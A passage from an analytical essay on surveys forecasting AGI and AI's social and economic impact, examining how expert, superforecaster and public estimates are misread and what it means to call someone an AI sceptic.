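*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger project that the institute has since set up. The panel, known as LEAP, answers questions every month for three years. Its experts are computer scientists, economists, people from the AI industry and policy researchers, and the institute compares them with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Murphy and colleagues report that the vast majority of the forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence. The news site Gizmodo reported this under the headline *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

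The experts disagree mainly about the date. The Forecasting Research Institute collected the experts' latest forecasts of AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026, using a demanding definition. A commercially available system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much as human labour.

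The median expert's 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it comes, implies a chance of roughly 40 per cent by 2050. The experts also put a quarter of the conditional probability before 2039 and three-quarters before 2065, which extends the calculation to other dates:

| By | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
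| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall figures are only approximate, because the median of a group's products need not equal the product of its medians. Three imaginary experts show how large the error can be:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if it comes | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Second expert | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Third expert | 80% | 90% | 72% |
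| Median | 80% | 50% | 15% |

The medians in the first two columns match the panel's, and their product is 40 per cent, but the median expert in this example gives AGI only a 15 per cent chance by 2050. If the first two experts swapped their answers about 2050, the median would be 48 per cent. The panel's true median could therefore be some way above or below 40 per cent.

Even so, the experts think AGI is very likely by the end of the century. The superforecasters, who supplied most of the "sceptics" in the 2023 study, gave the same 80 per cent and a slightly earlier median date, 2047. A journalist could truthfully write that the experts think AGI by 2050 is less likely than not, and readers might wrongly take that as a dismissal of AGI.

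### Electricity or agriculture?

AGI is defined by what AI can do, so the panel's forecasts of it don't cover how much society would change. To ask about that, the Forecasting Research Institute used the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their impact on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 (of the century), and agriculture is at level 9 (of the millennium). Level 10 is for events like the rise of humans.

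The average expert's 70 per cent chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040 is made up of 35 per cent for level 8, 24 per cent for level 9 and 11 per cent for level 10. The superforecasters' figures were 34, 23 and 8.5 per cent. Only levels 9 and 10 clearly amount to transformation, so the average expert gives transformation about a one-in-three chance within 14 years. By the standard of 2100, people with that forecast can hardly be sceptics, unless they think a transformation that hasn't come by 2040 will probably never come.

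This is higher than the 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, which seems odd if transformation depends on AGI. One reason may be that the figures for the scale are averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas the AGI figures are medians. Some experts may also think that AI can transform society without meeting the demanding definition of AGI. And "as important as agriculture" is vaguer than a list of occupations, so people may choose it more readily.

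The average also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that, across all their questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. An average of 35 per cent may therefore include some experts who think transformation by 2040 is likely and others who almost rule it out. The second group might include real sceptics, but readers can't identify them from the average alone.

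The public has the lowest expectations of the groups on the panel. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, which is closer to the level of credit cards than to that of electricity.

### The 23 per cent that was not a probability

The panel's number most often quoted for a sceptical view comes from 2025. Gizmodo reported that experts gave the tech leaders' timeline "only a 23% chance". The 23% was for a scenario of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently finds cures for cancer.

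The institute had not asked for that chance. As titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out, the question was what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best match out of three scenarios. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10 per cent chance. She expects 95 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15 per cent to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best answer is then

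0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15% = 23%.

Her answer is more than twice the probability she gives to rapid progress. Other experts probably misread the question and gave their own probability of rapid progress, as one superforecaster admitted doing. The institute corrected the wording of its report after titotal and another critic complained. It defended the question by arguing that a count of the panel's votes in 2030 will allow objective scoring, which isn't possible for a forecast of "rapid progress" itself. That is a good reason to ask the question, but the 23 per cent still can't serve as the experts' probability of rapid progress.

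The "slow" scenario for 2030, at the other end, is also easy to misinterpret. In it, AI is a capable assistant, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people and with occasional help. Karger and colleagues used a similar set of scenarios in their survey of economists. In their slow scenario, AI would also write literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.

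The critic who first raised the problem with the 23 per cent thinks even the slow scenario is too fast, with less than one chance in 1,000 of coming true by the end of 2030. He noted that forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Since the survey offered nothing slower, he would have to choose "slow", as would someone who expects exactly the progress that scenario describes. A "slow" answer can therefore mean anything from expecting a complete halt to expecting advances that would have astonished most people in 2020.

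Past forecasts give some reason to suspect that the panel's dates are too late. In the institute's 2022 tournament, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters in 2035. It happened in July 2025. In the spring of 2026 the panel's experts forecast that by the end of the year AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. But both are tests of ability, and a forecaster who underestimates how well AI will do on them may still be right about its effect on the economy.

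### What economists expect from very capable AI

Karger and colleagues tried to measure doubt about effects separately. Their sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents spent about eight hours on the survey on average, and the economists earned $100 an hour for up to ten hours. Respondents made forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and also forecast economic growth without any assumption about AI.

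On average the economists gave the slow scenario 39 per cent, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. Here too, respondents were predicting an expert panel's judgement, so these numbers are not quite probabilities of progress. The economists therefore put most of the weight on substantial advances, yet their median forecast of growth is close to the recent rate.

| Median forecast of annual US growth, 2045–2049 | With no assumption about AI | If AI progress is rapid by 2030 |
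|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The rapid scenario's AI would have existed for about fifteen years by the period in the table, yet the median economist expected only one extra percentage point of growth. An extra point a year for twenty years would leave output about 21 per cent higher. Even the AI experts' median is far below the growth rates people call explosive, and the typical AI expert gave only a 10 per cent chance of growth above 9.3 per cent.

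The economists gave rapid progress a 14 per cent chance, but their other answers show that most of them would keep their growth forecasts modest even if AI gained the ability. They share Carol's doubt about transformation, at least as measured by growth, and this is the clearest evidence of that doubt in any of these surveys. The 14 per cent figure alone could suggest that they doubt the ability, as Dan does.

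But the economists do expect a large change under rapid progress, though one smaller than the industrial revolution. They forecast that the share of adults who work or look for work would fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. The richest tenth of households would hold 80 per cent of all wealth. Economic growth would be similar to that after the Second World War, and participation would be similar to that before women entered the workforce in large numbers.

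Only about 3 per cent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, although weighting the answers for experience and region made little difference. The forecasts also stop at 2050. Someone who thinks, like Narayanan and Kapoor, that institutions need many decades to adapt could expect 3.5 per cent in 2050 and much more in 2080. So even here, a small part of the apparent doubt about AI's effects may be about when they will arrive.

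### Tasks or occupations?

In the longest-running surveys of AI researchers, a change of wording can move forecasts by more than half a century. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the surveys, asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. It asks others when machines will be able to do the same for every *occupation*, which it calls "full automation of labour". In the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), it told people answering the second question to ignore jobs in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

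Occupations consist of tasks. A machine that could do every task could do every occupation, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. The researchers put it much later every time:

| Year of survey | Respondents | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
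| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap dates back to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), whose combined forecast put full automation of labour 122 years away. The most recent figures are from December 2024, but AI Impacts published them only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, but suggests that differences in the definitions and questions may be part of the reason.

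One such difference is that in 2023 the people who were asked about occupations had first given dates for four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon may think of what can go wrong in an operation, while "every task" doesn't bring anything as specific to mind. If so, the date for occupations is later because of difficulties that people overlook when they answer about tasks. But it might also be later because people can't imagine a machine doing a familiar job.

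The samples are imperfect too. Only 10 per cent of the researchers replied in 2024, and Portfolio reports that those at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that AI researchers may be unusually optimistic about their own field, a bias that may work in the other direction. Neither bias can easily explain the gap between tasks and occupations, because both groups of respondents came from the same sample.

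The gap makes it risky to call someone a sceptic based on one answer. Suppose a sceptic is anyone who thinks full automation is unlikely by 2100. When asked about tasks in 2023, the researchers gave an even chance by 2047, so they clearly would not be sceptics. When asked about occupations, they gave slightly less than an even chance by 2100, which would make them mild sceptics. A year later, the even-chance date for occupations had moved to 2098, just two years inside the cutoff, so they would no longer count as sceptics on either question.

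A writer can therefore make AI researchers look bold by quoting their date for tasks, or cautious by quoting their date for occupations. Both dates are about what machines could do, so neither shows how much the researchers expect society to change.

A better test would be to ask the same person both questions. If she gave 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, an interviewer could ask what a surgeon does that is not a task. She might realise that her answers conflict and change one. Or she might name something she had not thought of when asked about "every task", such as taking responsibility for a patient. Her view on whether machines could ever do that would be a better guide to her scepticism than either date.

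## Is a person who is unsure a sceptic?

If you ask people whether AI will transform society, many will reply that nobody knows. Listeners often hear this as "probably not", because similar phrases mean that in ordinary conversation. Someone who says "I don't know that he'll come" usually expects him to stay at home. But an agnostic can't say whether transformation is likely, whereas a sceptic thinks it unlikely. (Sextus would have kept the word "sceptic" for the agnostic.)

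One way to tell a sceptic from someone who is unsure is to ask at what prices they would trade a bet. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if AI transforms society by 2100, leaving aside the problem of collecting the money. Someone who gives transformation a 5 per cent chance would sell the ticket for $20, and someone who gives it 80 per cent would buy it. An agnostic might say that the chance is somewhere between 10 and 70 per cent and that nothing she knows justifies a narrower range. She would buy the ticket for less than $10, sell it for more than $70, and do neither at prices in between. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that a rational person need not hold a precise probability when the available information doesn't support one.

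### From "uncertain" to "fine"

The economist Tyler Cowen centres his case for going ahead with AI on ignorance about the future. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) points out that nobody at the beginning of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come. He thinks people are bad at predicting even the medium-term effects of radical technologies. He therefore recommends responding to predictions that AI will destroy humanity with "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. He also warns that speculation makes people gloomy, because destruction is easier than creation and so easier to describe, while a future in which everything holds together is hard to picture.

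Cowen considers the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that we can't stay on the ground, because the long period without radical technological change is ending anyway. He thinks that if Americans held back, they would face the upheaval without the benefits, and perhaps a Chinese version of the same dangers. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", although he supports AI safety research and has funded some.

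Cowen is agnostic about what form AI's transformation will take, but he does expect a transformation, which makes him a hedged optimist rather than a sceptic. He calls AI a "truly major, transformational technological advance" and expects great upheavals, both good and bad. The title of a later essay by Cowen and Balwit (2025), *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?*, also shows how large a change he expects.

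In his reply to Cowen, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander accused him of reasoning that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. People would have no idea what was going to happen, and they wouldn't find that reassuring.

He then looks for a better version of Cowen's argument. One candidate is that disaster is only one of many possible outcomes. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, or traders who want uranium for their reactor. If somebody lists a hundred such stories and the aliens kill everyone in only one, the danger seems to be 1 per cent. But that figure depends on how inventive the person making the list is, because thinking of another hundred harmless stories would halve it.

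People can make the same mistake about transformation. Suppose there are 100 equally likely ways the century could go, and AI transforms society in 40 of them. Each of the 40 has only a 1 per cent chance, but together they make the chance of transformation 40 per cent. A future in which life in 2100 looks much as it does now is also a specific scenario, so Cowen's reasoning counts against it as well.

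*The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* describes a related problem in satellite tracking. In a simplified example, suppose two satellites collide if they pass within 10 metres of each other, and the tracking data place one of them somewhere along a 100-metre line centred on the other. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a collision is 20 per cent. If the tracking is a hundred times less precise, the line is 10 kilometres long and the calculated chance falls to 0.2 per cent, though the satellites are no safer. When a low probability comes from poor data, the sensible response is to get better data.

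Alexander's summary is not entirely fair to Cowen, who never wrote that everything would be fine. Cowen's case for going ahead also depends on his claims that nobody can preserve the old stability and that rival countries won't cooperate. Those claims may be wrong, but he does not infer them from ignorance. Alexander has a stronger objection to Cowen calling human extinction a "distant possibility", because that is a claim about probability and Cowen gives no number. Alexander, who put the chance at 33 per cent, asks whether "distant" means 33 per cent, 5 to 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* adds that some effects are easier to predict than others. Engineers can warn that a reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society.

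### From "uncertain" to "likely"

Uncertainty does not make transformation likely either. Being unable to rule it out means only that its probability is above zero, yet people often reason as though it were high.

Alexander comes close to a more sophisticated version of this error when he says that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 per cent chance. His example is the meaningless question "are bloxors greeblic?" This rule works badly for AI because the answer depends on how somebody divides up the possibilities. If the options are "transformation by 2100" and "no transformation by 2100", each gets 50 per cent. If they are "little effect", "an effect like electricity's" and "an effect like the industrial revolution's", transformation gets 33 per cent, though nobody has learned anything new.

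*What are the odds?* (2025) shows the same problem in an estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity. Disaster requires four safeguards to fail. A person who knows nothing about them gives each an even chance of failing, so the chance of disaster is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. The person then notices that one safeguard could work in either of two ways, one of which is impossible if AI has the wrong aims. If they treat the two ways as equally likely, that safeguard's chance of failure rises from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of disaster rises by half, to about 9.4 per cent.

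The philosopher Brian Weatherson thinks such rules let people assign probabilities too easily. In *Should We Respond to Evil with Indifference?* (2005), he argues that people start out uncertain and have to do some work before they can legitimately treat a proposition as a risk with known odds. Alexander, however, mainly uses the 50 per cent rule as a challenge. If Cowen prefers another number, he can't give ignorance as his reason and should argue for it. That demand is reasonable, but it also applies to people who say 50 per cent.

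### Why a sceptic might prepare

Someone who gives transformation a 5 per cent chance is a sceptic, but they may still have reason to prepare for it. A simple rule for such decisions is to act if

probability × loss > cost,

where the loss is the harm that preparing would prevent. Suppose an unprepared country would lose 1,000 units of wealth in a transformation, and that preparing costs 20. With a probability of 0.05, the expected loss is 0.05 × 1,000, or 50, so the country should prepare. It will probably turn out to have wasted the 20, just as most people who insure their homes never have a fire.

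The result depends on how well the preparation works. If it prevents only a quarter of the loss, the expected benefit falls to 12.5, which is less than the cost.

In the original example, preparing is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 20/1,000, or 2 per cent. A researcher whom Marcus quoted in his newsletter recommends working out such thresholds first, because a probability of disaster matters only for particular decisions. Even a large disagreement about the probability can then make no difference to the decision. A sceptic at 5 per cent and a believer at 80 per cent should both prepare, while of two sceptics at 1 and 3 per cent, only the one at 3 per cent should.

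The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell applies similar reasoning to existential catastrophe in *X-risk agnosticism*. He says he would trust a nearby nuclear reactor to have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing catastrophically in his lifetime, but would still want it to have safety engineers. He leans towards a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe this century from all causes, and admits that this number is basically made up. But he does not see how he could rule out every method of estimation that gives a higher one.

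Suppose someone gives 10 per cent of their confidence to a method that puts the risk at 10 per cent, and the rest to a method that puts it at 0.01 per cent. Their overall estimate is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.01%, or about 1 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the method they trust less. Further arguments for the reassuring method will hardly lower the estimate unless they also reduce confidence in the alarming one. Chappell wants some resources to go to studying and reducing the risks, but does not think this reasoning justifies spending nearly everything on prevention. He regards total complacency as the extreme position.

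### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject the use of these probabilities in government. They say a forecaster can justify a probability only from similar past events, a reliable theory, or personal judgement. For asteroids, scientists can combine thousands of observed small impacts with the physics of large ones. For human extinction caused by AI, Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters have only judgement.

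Judgements differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. In the example with a loss of 1,000 and a cost of 20, these figures give expected losses of 30 and 3.8, so the median expert would prepare and the median superforecaster would not. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a fairly worried AI expert's estimate was at least 100 times that of a fairly unworried superforecaster.

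Past accuracy can't show which group to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. She exaggerates every risk below that, sometimes by a factor of thousands, but these make up few of her forecasts and hardly affect her score. Identifying the better forecaster with 95 per cent confidence would take roughly a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

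They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to work on it. If somebody counts extinction as an almost unlimited loss, the decision rule calls for drastic action however small the probability. Pascal argued similarly that even a slight chance of eternal damnation was reason enough to believe in God.

This is a strong objection to restricting AI on the basis of a survey average, but a weaker one to using probabilities at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, and they think forecasts of AI's economic effects are more useful than forecasts of extinction. Forecasts of transformation fall in between, since forecasters can build a record on yearly growth but not on a whole century.

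Governments also have to make decisions when they lack a reliable estimate. In the example, a government that refuses to estimate the probability, and therefore doesn't prepare, behaves the same way as one that puts it below 2 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that, under uncertainty, the risk could also be high, so governments should check that their policies would help in that case too. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions would probably increase the risk, but the reader objected that people who distrust all the estimates can't be confident of that.

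### Cautious forecasts and cautious plans

A forecast of small effects can lead to a reckless decision, even though people often call such a forecast "conservative". *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* quotes a 2001 example from Yudkowsky about a toll bridge. When planning the bridge's income, it is conservative to assume that half as many people as expected will drive across. When deciding how strong to make the bridge, it is conservative to assume that ten times as many people as expected will drive across, mostly in fifteen-ton trucks.

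When a finance ministry forecasts tax revenue, it should probably assume that AI will bring little growth. When it assesses whether unemployment insurance could survive a shock, it should consider what would happen if AI replaced many workers. The same official could sensibly make both assumptions, and neither would show whether she was a sceptic.

A commenter objected that some precautions are like worrying that a bridge will speed up its traffic a million times. The essay's author replied that he wanted people to act on their own estimates when these were as high as one in ten, not to plan for every remote possibility. In the 2022 survey of AI researchers, 48 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI's long-term effects would be extremely bad, yet he saw little matching concern in their public discussions. He complained that people rarely distinguish "this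 isn't what I mainly expect" from "this is laughably unlikely".

The commenter suggested that many people may be able to distinguish only about three levels of probability, so that "10 per cent" just means "less than half". If so, a survey answer of 10 per cent is a poor guide to what a person believes or ought to do.

### Who has to prove what?

Sceptics often say that the other side has to make the case. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, took this position about people who fear extinction. Many people take it about transformation, arguing that most technologies have not transformed society, so we should assume that AI won't until somebody proves otherwise.

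Alexander objects to treating a lack of proof as proof of the opposite. He recalls that in early 2020 some doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, but that this was because nobody had done a study. In such cases, he advises making a best guess, usually by starting from how often similar things have happened.

It is hard to decide what counts as similar, even in ordinary political forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who noted that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. With AI, the risk estimate can depend on which comparison is chosen. Alexander imagines one person arguing that none of a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture wiped out humanity, so the risk is about 0 per cent. Another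 replies that more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times, so the risk is about 100 per cent. Alexander says members of the online forum LessWrong call this "reference class tennis".

His two comparisons concern extinction, but people can make similar comparisons about transformation. The counts in this table are rough, and they depend on crediting steam with the industrial revolution, which historians might dispute.

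| What AI is compared with | Past cases | Cases that brought transformation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions since the start of agriculture | About 100 | 1 (steam) | 1% |
| Periods of 74 years in the last 12,000 | About 160 | 2 (the agricultural and industrial revolutions) | 1% |
| General-purpose technologies | 4 (steam, electricity, computers, the internet) | 1 (steam) | 25% |
| Technologies that can do most human work | 0 | 0 | None |

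Every rate in the table is below one half, so it is reasonable to start by thinking that transformation is unlikely. But a starting point of 25 per cent takes much less evidence to overcome than one of 1 per cent. Someone who can't choose between them might weight them equally, as Chappell does with his rival methods, and start at 13 per cent. That person would be a sceptic, but their estimate would be well above the 2 per cent at which preparing was worthwhile in the example.

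The real disagreement between sceptics and believers is in the last row of the table. Under deBoer's post about his bet, one reader compared AI with 3D printing, which enthusiasts had expected to replace traditional manufacturing. In that reader's view, it achieved perhaps a tenth of what they promised. Another replied that a computer that can drive a car or tell jokes is a different sort of thing from a new machine for making parts. The two readers can't use the history of inventions to settle whether AI is different in this way.

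The burden of proof also depends on what people are trying to decide. A criminal court presumes innocence, however many defendants are guilty, because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that anyone who wants the state to limit people's freedom because a risk is high must justify that estimate. This is a good principle for legislation, but it doesn't mean that the risk is low. It could also put the burden on a sceptic. A government that wanted to abolish retraining schemes because AI would never affect many jobs would have to defend that forecast.

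### When the argument is about the word

Some disputes about who is a sceptic would continue even if everybody agreed on the facts. The philosopher David Chalmers, in his 2011 paper "Verbal Disputes", proposed a test for such cases. The two sides try to state their disagreement without using the disputed word. If they find nothing left to disagree about, the dispute was only about the word.

Suppose Nina, a teacher, calls her colleague Omar an AI sceptic, and he objects. They agree to drop the word, and Nina says instead that Omar doubts AI will be transformative. He denies it, so they drop "transformative" too. Omar then says he expects machines to do half of today's office work and economic growth to reach 4 per cent a year. Nina expects the same, so they disagreed only about what to call that outcome. But she expects it in 2040 and he expects it in 2070. This disagreement affects whether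 their school should change what it teaches this decade.

Cowen and Alexander both expect AI to change the world. If they were banned from using the phrase "radical uncertainty", they would still disagree, but they would have to discuss how likely extinction is and whether slowing down is possible.

People keep arguing about the label "sceptic" partly because it is useful. It can suggest a careful person who isn't fooled by advertising, or a stubborn one who hasn't kept up. "Optimist" is just as flexible. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI causing doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that figure was about a thousand times too high for the label, which would put the limit near 0.015 per cent.

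Firm sceptics have a reason to reserve the word "sceptic" for themselves. A teacher who commented on deBoer's post described a training session on AI as "'skeptical' but not actually skeptical". The session was measured in tone but was based on the assumption that language models were a step towards general intelligence, which the teacher thought absurd. On this view, anyone who debates whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2045 has already conceded the main point. The complaint is fair when a discussion of dates leaves no room for "never". But some people discuss dates because they have considered "never" and rejected it, so they have not conceded anything they wanted to defend.

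Believers gain something different by using the label broadly. If Karpathy and LeCun are sceptics, a believer can say that even the sceptics now expect human-level AI within a decade or so, which sounds like a concession. Toner did find that some people's forecasts have become earlier. But people who always expected AI to change the world, and doubted only the date or the method, have not changed sides. A change of mind among the economists who expect only modest growth even from very capable AI would be more telling.
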